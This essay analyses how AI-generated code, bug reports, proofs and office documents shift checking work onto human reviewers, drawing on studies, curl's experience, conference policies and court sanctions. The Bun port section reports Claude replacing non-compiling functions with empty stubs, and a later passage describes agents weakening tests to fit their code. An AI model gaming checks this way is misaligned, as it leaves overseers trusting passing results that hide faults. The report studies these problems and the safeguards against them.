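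The evidence lacks an experiment that varies reviewers' load. Such an experiment would give the same reviewers realistic changes with planted faults, five a day in some weeks and fifteen a day in others, and count the faults they catch. The results could replace the 80% and 60% in the earlier calculation, which are illustrative.

### Knowledge that comes from writing

Reviewers can recover from overload once the queue shortens, but not knowing the code would be harder to recover from. Most of the work of review is understanding the change, as Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said, and developers have usually gained that understanding by writing similar code, breaking it, and finding out why it broke.

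Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn this way when AI helps. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A random half got a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used, without help from AI.

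The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. AI did not make people clearly faster overall, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes asking it questions. However, everyone with AI finished, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the errors that people working without AI had to solve themselves. It was smallest on questions about reading code, a skill both groups had practiced.

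How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Twelve of them left the writing or the debugging to the AI, and their groups averaged under 40%. Another twelve asked it to explain things, and their groups averaged 65% or more, close to the people without AI. Two of those twelve let the assistant write all the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. That is encouraging, because it suggests that people need to work the code out but don't have to write it themselves to do so. However, the groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have been the ones who asked more questions.

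Anthropic, where Tamkin works, argues that the result matters for oversight because people will need these skills to catch AI's errors. The trial supports only half of that argument, by showing that people who lean on AI learn less about a new tool in half an hour. It did not have them review code afterwards, retest them a month later, or examine whether experienced engineers forget what they already know. The other half, that reviewers who know less catch fewer faults, is very plausible, but the evidence for it is what reviewers say about their own work.

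Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be greater with coding agents, which require even less effort from the user than a chat window does. If they are right, the loss won't appear in review records for some time, because most of today's senior reviewers learned to code without AI. This is the mechanism behind the "missing junior loop" in Catalini and colleagues' theory.

### Slower and thinner at the same time

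At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, changes took over 50% longer to get approved and drew more comments. At the company studied by He and colleagues, more and more changes passed without any human comment. That company's records show both patterns at once, although they look like opposite responses to the same pressure.

He and colleagues tracked the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge. Across all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell because fewer changes were getting a substantive review. For changes that did get one, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

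Whether a firm's average review time rises or falls can therefore depend on how many changes it approves without careful review. Suppose careful review takes 60 hours and quick approval takes ten, and two firms each review 40% of their changes carefully. Both average 30 hours. Then the load rises, and careful review takes 75 hours at both firms. The first still reviews 40% of its changes carefully, and its average rises to 36 hours. The second cuts the share to 20%, and its average falls to 23 hours. An outsider comparing the averages would conclude that the first firm had a review bottleneck and the second had fixed it, though careful review had slowed equally in both.

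Similarly, an increase in comments doesn't prove that reviewers read the typical change more closely. The average number of human comments on a developer's changes rose at the company after the mandate, even though a smaller share of changes got a comment. Reviewers may have concentrated on the changes that worried them. Some of the extra comments may also have been instructions to agents, which Duma and colleagues found to be common.

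The amount of extra work probably explains much of the remaining difference. A firm with a third more pull requests can move people to review and keep its standards. If pull requests triple and the number of reviewers grows by only half, each reviewer has twice as many to handle, and either speed or standards must fall. The company in He and colleagues' study had also announced a public target for merged pull requests, which rewards whatever gets changes merged. Woodruff notes that 79.1% of Chen and Stratton's firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

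Findings are less consistent on where an individual AI-written change loses time. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, with no more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds. Among LinearB's customers, *AI in software development* reports that agents' pull requests waited 17.6 hours for a reviewer, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work, but then went through review faster. Reviewers might be putting off changes that look tedious, then either approving them with little scrutiny or rejecting them quickly. Quick rejection is at least as likely, since fewer than a third of the AI changes in LinearB's data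 were merged within 30 days.

Elapsed time is a poor guide to attention. The reviewers Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their early period and 13.5 hours in their late one, while writing fewer comments. For most of those hours, the changes must have been waiting for review. To know whether its reviewers are coping, a company would have to track the time for substantive reviews separately from the rest, track the share of changes that get one, and occasionally plant a fault to see who finds it.

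## Open source, mathematics and office work: when the sender does not pay for the checking

A company pays both the developer who submits a change and the colleague who reviews it. If reviewers fall behind, a manager can tell developers to submit less or to check more themselves. Open-source projects and conferences have less control, because much of what they review comes from strangers who do none of the work of judging it. With AI, people can send something that looks serious with almost no effort, but checking whether it is right can still take the recipient hours.

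### What effort used to tell the reader

Suppose a company pays outsiders $500 for each real security flaw they report, and preparing a report takes $200 worth of a researcher's time. Sending a report pays off only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. If 40% of the reports are right and the company spends $75 reading each one, it spends about $190 on reading for every real flaw.

With AI, preparing a report costs $1, and sending it pays off if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being right. If only 1% of reports are now right, the company has to read 100 of them to find one real flaw, at a cost of $7,500. This can happen even if every sender is honest, since each spends $1 for an expected return of $5.

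The company also loses a way to judge reports before checking them. A long, careful report used to mean that somebody had probably worked on it for days, so readers could take it seriously. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes the same loss for code, where opening a pull request now takes so little effort that maintainers can't tell careful work from a first attempt by looking at the queue.

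The best measurement of this loss comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real employers can also look at ratings and past work, but the change in employers' willingness to pay was observed in actual hiring.

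Checking AI output can cost hundreds of times as much as generating it. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the programmer Daniel Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, a vendor of security tools. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time each, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. A company that scans its own program can choose to review only the 1,000 findings marked as most serious, but a stranger who scans somebody else's program can send in all 3,560.

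### Security reports at curl

Stenberg leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet that is installed on billions of devices. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more reports that AI had made up. In one that Stenberg analyzes in his slides, the faulty function, the crash and the debugging log were all invented.

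He tried several ways to stop them, which LWN, a news site about free software, described in its report on one of his earlier talks. A form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

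With no prize on offer, bad reports nearly stopped, but in March the project began to receive more reports than ever, and most were good. In the example above, by contrast, reports should stop altogether, because a prize of zero makes even a $1 report a waste of money. By April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and the team confirmed 15% to 16% of them as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Many of the rest described ordinary bugs.

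The end of the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but it can't explain why volume and quality rose together. Better tools probably can. AI now often produces a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be a difficult part of a researcher's job. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that it now takes a prompt or two. By October, all the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI in some way.

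### Why better reports take more time

With one search, a reviewer can dismiss a report that cites an invented function. If the report is plausible, someone has to verify the claim, judge how much it matters, write a fix, work out when the fault entered the code, write a public advisory and keep in touch with the reporter. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer.

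In May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he now spent almost all his days on them and was working longer than ever. According to his weekly email of 24 October, about ten a day arrived over one October weekend and the days after it. If each took four hours to assess, ten a day would occupy five people full time.

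A scan by Anthropic in November shows how accurate reports can still be a poor use of reviewers' time. Curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic looks for security flaws in important open-source projects, and received a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
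| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong one proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. That would be an excellent result in a test of accuracy, but most of the problems hardly mattered. AI models try combinations of options that no user is likely to choose, and users had never run into most of these bugs. About two weeks after the email, 11 of them were still not fixed, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the program.

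Curl has nevertheless gained a great deal from AI. The project also runs AI tools on its own code, and by May these had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. It confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026; as of May, its total since the 1990s was 188. Attackers could have found many of those flaws with the same tools, so the time spent on them was worthwhile. Unlike the project's own scans, however, outsiders' reports arrive at times it can't choose.

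The curl project also can't ignore minor reports. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that if curl refuses to register a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it. Since 26 October, the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work over more people but not to reduce the work per report. The drawback is that attackers learn of minor flaws somewhat earlier.

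This is strong evidence of a review bottleneck in one project. Reports arrived faster than a skilled team could comfortably judge them, and other work had to wait. According to the slides, confirmed problems are usually quick to fix, so the constraint is assessment. The November scan is less clear evidence because the team also had to write most of the fixes, and a shortage of people to fix bugs differs from a shortage of people to review reports.

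The evidence is thinner for other projects. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others saw the same trend, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had the problem were surely more likely to reply. The replies show that curl is not an isolated case, but they don't show how many projects are overloaded or by how much.

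### Limits on outside contributions

In October 2026 curl cut the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg suspects that some people paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand the change their agent made. If so, a reviewer who asks why the code works that way will get another AI-written explanation and have to work out the answer herself.

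GitHub has built such limits into its site. In February it let maintainers turn off pull requests or restrict them to approved collaborators, and in June it let them cap the number of open pull requests per outside contributor, with exceptions for people they trust. A cap brings back some of the effort once required of contributors, because someone with two slots and ten AI-written changes has to decide which two are worth a maintainer's time. Closing a project to outsiders saves more time, but it also shuts out newcomers who might have become reviewers.

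In February, GitHub described maintainers' new rules on AI contributions as a rational response to an imbalance. GitHub's moderation tools are good evidence that many maintainers asked for help, but they don't show how long maintainers spend on unwanted changes. Open source work has also continued despite the influx. Mitchell reports in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* that the number of pull requests merged on GitHub nearly doubled in the year to May 2026. That total includes people merging their own work, so it could rise even if strangers' contributions go unread.

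### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

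OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on the same faulty construction. The share withdrawn, 0.4%, doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody could have read all the others in a day. The episode is more useful as an example of how errors spread. If the mistake had gone unnoticed for a year, mathematicians might have built many more papers on it.

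OpenAI reduced this risk for readers by publishing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. A person still has to check the rest. If 400 papers had no Lean version and each took a specialist a 40-hour week to check, the whole set would take 16,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's work. OpenAI estimates that producing results on all 372 problems took the equivalent of roughly 1,100 hours of computing.

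In practice, nobody will check all the manuscripts. Mathematicians read the papers that bear on their own work, and a result no one needs can go unread without delaying anyone. The manuscripts are therefore evidence of a review bottleneck only for results that other people want to use. OpenAI has at least offered to help with the checking. It says it will keep adding Lean proofs and will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

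### A proof that is checked and a proof that people understand

A month later, Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central problem in quantum computing theory that had been open for well over a decade. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about random data can't use exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. PSI's research system found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) came with a complete version in Lean.

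Correctness was not the problem, because a complete Lean proof rules out errors in the argument, provided that the formal statement matches the conjecture. An earlier attempted proof had turned out to be wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, blogged about that attempt in 2019, as he recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

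But a mathematician can't tell from a computer's acceptance of a proof why the theorem is true, or whether the method would work on her own problem. PSI shared the proof with four researchers at MIT and Stanford, who worked to understand it and wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They arranged the argument in four main steps and explained how each relates to earlier work. They accepted weaker numerical bounds than the original proof gives to make the main ideas clearer.

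Their exposition, prepared with help from Anthropic's public models, is dated one day after PSI's announcement, so human understanding doesn't have to lag far behind. But a single theorem took the attention of four experts. Anthropic and PSI did not pay them, and they did not intend to publish the article in a journal or at a conference. Experts are less likely to volunteer for the two-hundredth result in a collection of 372 than for a famous conjecture.

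Whether human reading is a bottleneck in mathematics depends on what counts as finished work. A proof checker such as Lean can do most of the work of confirming that a statement is true. But mathematicians who also want to teach the result and build on its ideas have to understand it first, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't reduce that work much.

### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

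STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written this second goal into its 2027 rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says the problem is authors who can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. Such authors could not answer questions at the conference. They also may not know how high its standards are, so they would not hold back weaker papers as regular authors do.

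Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. For each paper, an author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. The author must be visible and give the talk personally, although AI may help with the slides. Under the video instructions, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

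The video makes the sender do some work again, and how much depends on how well they understand the proof. An author who knows it can record a talk in an afternoon, while someone who got it from a model with a single prompt has to study it first. A reviewer may need only a few minutes to notice that the speaker doesn't understand the proof. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers, and that the cap may hurt students whose adviser has many papers.

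The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665 papers. Some may have dropped out, because papers could join the list before the video deadline and the conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. A cap of five papers per author does little if the growth comes from new authors who each submit one.

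The committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three readers, 800 papers come to about 24 reviews per member and 1,665 come to about 50, before outside reviewers take a share. Submissions to two other theory conferences also rose from a year earlier, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

These counts are much better evidence than anecdotes. They show that the load on reviewers has jumped, which the committee attributes to AI. They don't show that reviewing has become worse or that good papers now lose out to bad ones, and part of the increase may be excellent work that authors could not have finished without AI. A conference could test whether reviewing has become worse by giving the same papers to two separate committees and checking whether they agree less often than in years with fewer submissions.

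### Office work and "workslop"

Outside software and research, few organisations log who checked a document or how long the check took. The best-known figures come from a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, which Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Harvard Business Review*. Forty per cent said they had received "workslop" in the previous month, meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance, which the researchers converted into a cost of $186 per month for each person affected.

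The survey has serious weaknesses. Recipients had to guess whether AI had written what they received, and recall how long they had spent on it. Nobody asked them how much time they used to lose to bad work by people, so the results don't show how much AI added. BetterUp, whose research arm ran the survey with a Stanford laboratory, sells coaching to companies that worry about such problems.

The $186 figure also leaves out the time the sender saved. If a colleague saves three hours by letting AI write a report and the recipient spends two extra hours repairing it, the company gains an hour. If the colleague saves only one hour, the company loses one. The survey mainly covered the recipient's side, so it can't distinguish these cases.

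An experiment from the early days of ChatGPT suggests the opposite. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time. Experienced people in the same occupations, who did not know which texts involved AI, rated the ChatGPT group's work higher. But these graders only had to judge how good the texts were, and a recipient discovers that a confident paragraph has no substance when they have to act on it.

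*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in conditions closer to ordinary office work. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly given an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The trial did not separately measure the time people spent checking AI text. It also compared people with colleagues at the same firms, so if the assistant's users sent longer or worse messages, the comparison group would have done some of the extra reading, making the assistant look better than it was.

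Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) come closest to documenting the work that AI creates for people who don't use it. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who did not use them. Teachers, for example, now had to look for AI-written homework. This is sound evidence that the work of checking can fall to other people, but the study didn't measure how many hours those people spend on it.

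In office work, it is well documented that checking shifts to recipients, but nobody knows by how much. Nobody has shown that this shift limits how much an office gets done. A strong test would give AI to randomly chosen teams and measure how long recipients spend checking those teams' reports.

### A court that sent back the bill

Courts sometimes put a figure on the cost of checking. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, one of the plaintiff's lawyers used AI tools in 2025 to draft an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at another law firm, who did not know that AI had helped write it. They put the material into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

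Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the matter, found the cited authorities persuasive enough to look them up, but could not find some of them. When he asked about two, the lawyers sent a corrected brief that contained other errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,100, most of it for his own fees and the rest towards the other side's costs.

The order reversed the usual arrangement by making the senders pay for the checking. Courts are better placed to do this than open-source projects, which can ban an account but can't charge its owner. But the penalty works only if somebody catches the error, and that requires reading every citation. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has catalogued hundreds of decisions involving material that AI made up. His list is strong evidence that the problem recurs, but it includes only cases where a court noticed, and it doesn't measure whether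 judges now take longer to decide other cases.

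## What machines can check

A program with access to a legal database could have found the invented cases in the *Lacey* brief within seconds. It would have had more trouble judging whether the real cases supported the lawyers' argument. Software teams can hand some of their checking to tests, AI reviewers and proof checkers, but this saves human time only if people can rely on the results without repeating the checks.

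### A test suite in place of reading

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. A person can see at a glance whether it passed or failed.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how far a team can get with tests it already has. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and the port took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing.

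The finished change added just over a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, the careful pace in Kemerer and Paulk's study, reading it would have taken one person about two and a half working years. Sumner merged it once Bun's test suite passed on every platform. The suite has roughly 60,000 tests, which together make over a million checks.

The suite was a good substitute for reading the code, partly because it existed before the port and Sumner made sure Claude had not skipped or deleted any tests. Its tests are TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. The port also had to do what the old program did, so nobody had to decide again what counted as correct.

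Sumner also had two separate copies of Claude review every change, and he read much of the code himself next to the Zig original. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point he asked for code that compiled, and Claude replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty stubs. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

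Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the test suite can't be relied on this heavily. He asks why the old version had so many bugs if the suite was good enough to catch everything. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the last release written in Zig, so the suite had clearly missed many.

The port only had to be no worse than the old program, and the suite tests that fairly well, though Kelley is right that passing it doesn't show that the new code is correct. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, where the new version broke something that used to work. In one, a line of Zig both updated a list and checked the result. Rust drops such checks from the version users get, so the update disappeared too. In another, Claude left in a placeholder that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million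 to about 270,000, which would affect only large projects.

Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he published the figure in July, before the first stable release. By then the new version had already had some heavy use in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had run on it since June, as the programmer Willison (2026) confirmed on his own copy.

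### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Few jobs suit this method as well as a port. A new feature has no old program to compare it with, so somebody has to write new tests, and often the agent that writes the code writes them too. In the invoice example, an agent converted at the wrong exchange rate and wrote the same mistake into its tests.

Suppose an agent's code has ten faults. Six are slips, such as a missing step, and four come from misunderstanding what the customer wants. The agent's own tests might catch five of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, because the agent based the expected results on those same misunderstandings. Tests written by a colleague who has talked to the customer might catch five slips and three misunderstandings. In both cases, every test passes once the agent has fixed the faults it caught, but the code ships with five faults in the first case and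 two in the second.

An agent that can edit the tests may weaken them to fit the code, much as Claude used stubs to satisfy the compiler. A team can prevent this by locking the existing tests. It can also have a second agent, which hasn't seen the code, write new tests from the customer's requirements. Those tests will catch the invoice error only if the requirements mention the exchange rate.

Tests written by the same agent that wrote the code are still worth having, because slips are common and running the tests finds them with little effort. Tests can also make human review quicker. An accountant who can't read code can tell in seconds whether a €100 invoice dated 3 March should come to $108. If she confirms a few dozen such results, the tests no longer depend only on the agent's understanding.

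### AI reviewers and the advice that developers ignore

An AI reviewer takes a proposed change, its description and usually the rest of the repository, and returns comments in ordinary language. Any comment may be wrong or trivial, so somebody has to judge it.

In a study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions AI agents made, compared with 56.5% of those people made. But the agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Developers did not adopt the other 73,000 or so suggestions from agents and 11,000 from people.

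Whether those 73,000 were bad advice depends on why developers passed them over. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0%, the agent had found a real problem but the developer fixed it a different way, and in 16.4% the change was unnecessary or already made. Most of the others were matters of taste, or problems that the developer put off or claimed to have fixed.

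If the suggestions that got no reply were similar to those that did, about 24% of all AI suggestions were wrong, 17% were adopted as written, and the remaining 59% were neither. That assumption is very uncertain, because at least 85% of the conversations an agent started ended with its first comment. Developers may have seen at once that those comments were useless, or may not have read them.

Authors also have more reason to follow a person's advice. They often need that person's approval to merge, and it's rude to ignore a colleague, whereas they can ignore a bot without consequence. People are also more selective about offering ready-made code, which they did in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for agents.

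Developers can rate AI comments much more favorably when asked to judge each one. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a system at Ericsson that produced 206 findings. Developers judged 96% of them correct but thought only 69% of the correct ones were important enough to fix. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI advice is wrong and better evidence that there is too much of it. The curl team also found there was too much when 36 of 45 AI-reported vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs.

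An AI reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 174 past changes to open-source projects, each with one known defect. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, wrote useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems, which ran on models that are now fairly old, found about a third. A team that judged its AI reviewer by the share of comments developers found useful might therefore be satisfied with a tool that misses more than 90% of defects.

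### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Newer models do much better. The benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* contains 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people confirmed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the changes were merged and missed the other half, which were fixed later. The agents reviewed each change without knowing that it contained a bug.

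The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. A review took about ten minutes and cost $3. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that AI review costs somewhat more on badly structured code, but it is still far cheaper than an engineer's time.

| Share of all bugs | Agent caught it | Agent missed it |
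|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 39.8% | 10.2% |
| Human reviewers missed it | 32.1% | 17.9% |

The agent found almost two thirds of the bugs that people had missed, which is strong evidence that AI review adds something. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught. Agents were better than people at spotting severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

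These figures leave out false alarms. The agent wrote about six comments per change, and every change in the benchmark had a bug. If only one change in ten had such a bug, and the agent commented just as much on sound code, a developer would have to read about 600 comments for every 100 changes, and about seven would point to one of these bugs. Some of the others would be useful, but a hurried developer may well stop reading before she reaches the important ones.

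When agents missed a bug, they had usually looked in the right place. The leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read, and ran code in only 8% of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was meant to do, and none noticed that the code didn't do it.

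Agents also did up to 25.5% worse on changes from two large repositories at one company. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, and finding the rest often required knowledge of the project. Only a few colleagues have that knowledge, and they are the reviewers whose time a company most needs to save.

### When the agent reviews first

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, from before AI review until agents were doing some of the reviewing. Review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that took up agents quickly. There was no clear change in projects that had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers before agents arrived.

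Reviews were fastest when an agent went first or several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of these reviews, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then added one short comment. One reviewer couldn't reproduce the bug that a change was supposed to fix, but approved the change because it looked reasonable.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster reviews were not better, but their evidence is weak. They measured quality by counting warning signs, such as a review that takes more than two days or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. Reviews involving AI had more warning signs, mainly because the same reviewer kept appearing. But this happens automatically when a project sends every change to the same bot, and it is a poor measure of whether more bugs got through.

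The short human comments are more worrying. If the person relies on the agent's summary, the agent is the only reviewer, even though the project's records will show that a human approved the change.

### Proofs that nobody needs to read

A proof checker such as Lean needs only a precise statement and a proof of it. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how long it is, so this kind of checking is well suited to proofs that AI can produce quickly and in large numbers.

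Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Because a computer checked the proof, nobody has to read its 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems to know that the theorem follows. A reader needs to check only the theorem's statement (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) and the definitions and assumptions it relies on.

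Proofs about software used to take too much expert work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). The proofs come to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

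The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. A proof can cover every possible input, which is impractical with testing even when the input is only ten bytes long. Such an input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take nearly 40 billion years.

A proof's coverage can still be narrow. Some proofs show that a test program built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They apply only to single-threaded versions for one family of chips, and they don't cover library functions that the test program never calls.

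### Proving the right thing

A proof checker also can't determine whether a statement is worth proving. Suppose a team wants a program that sorts a list of customers, and states the requirement as "the output is in alphabetical order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI system could prove that it does. The team also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but real requirements have many more places where an omission could go unnoticed.

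Freedom from memory errors is a good target for machine checking because nearly everyone wants it, whatever the program is for. But an image library with no memory errors could still show every photograph upside down. To check the accounting software's currency conversion, somebody would have to state formally that invoices convert at the exchange rate on the invoice date. An AI system could write that statement, but only someone who knows what the customer meant can judge whether it is right.

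How much reading a proof saves therefore depends on how long the statement is compared with the program. If 200 lines describe everything that matters about a library of 50,000 lines, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs one hour instead of 250. If the program consists mostly of tax rules and exceptions, the statement may be almost as long as the code, and a proof saves little reading. Fewer people can read formal statements than ordinary code, so a company might replace a shortage of reviewers with a shortage of people who understand specifications.

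### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A team may hope that a second check will catch whatever the first one missed. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 4% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, they jointly miss 20%, and the second one adds nothing. In between, the joint miss rate is

p² + c·p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each checker misses and c is the correlation between their misses.

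| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

The October benchmark deliberately used a sample in which human reviewers had missed half of the bugs. The best agent missed 28.1%. If their misses were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 14% of the bugs. It was 17.9%, a correlation of about 0.17. An agent and a person therefore make a fairly good pair, although the true correlation may be higher because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found.

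AI reviewers seem much more likely to miss the same bugs. In another experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, three different models reviewed the same changes and an agent merged their findings. Each model alone missed 42% to 44% of the bugs. If their misses had been unrelated, all three would have missed only 8% of the bugs. The merged review still missed 40%, at about three and a half times the cost of a single review. Three runs of the same model did no worse. The merging agent may have thrown out some correct findings, so the models' misses may overlap less than these figures suggest.

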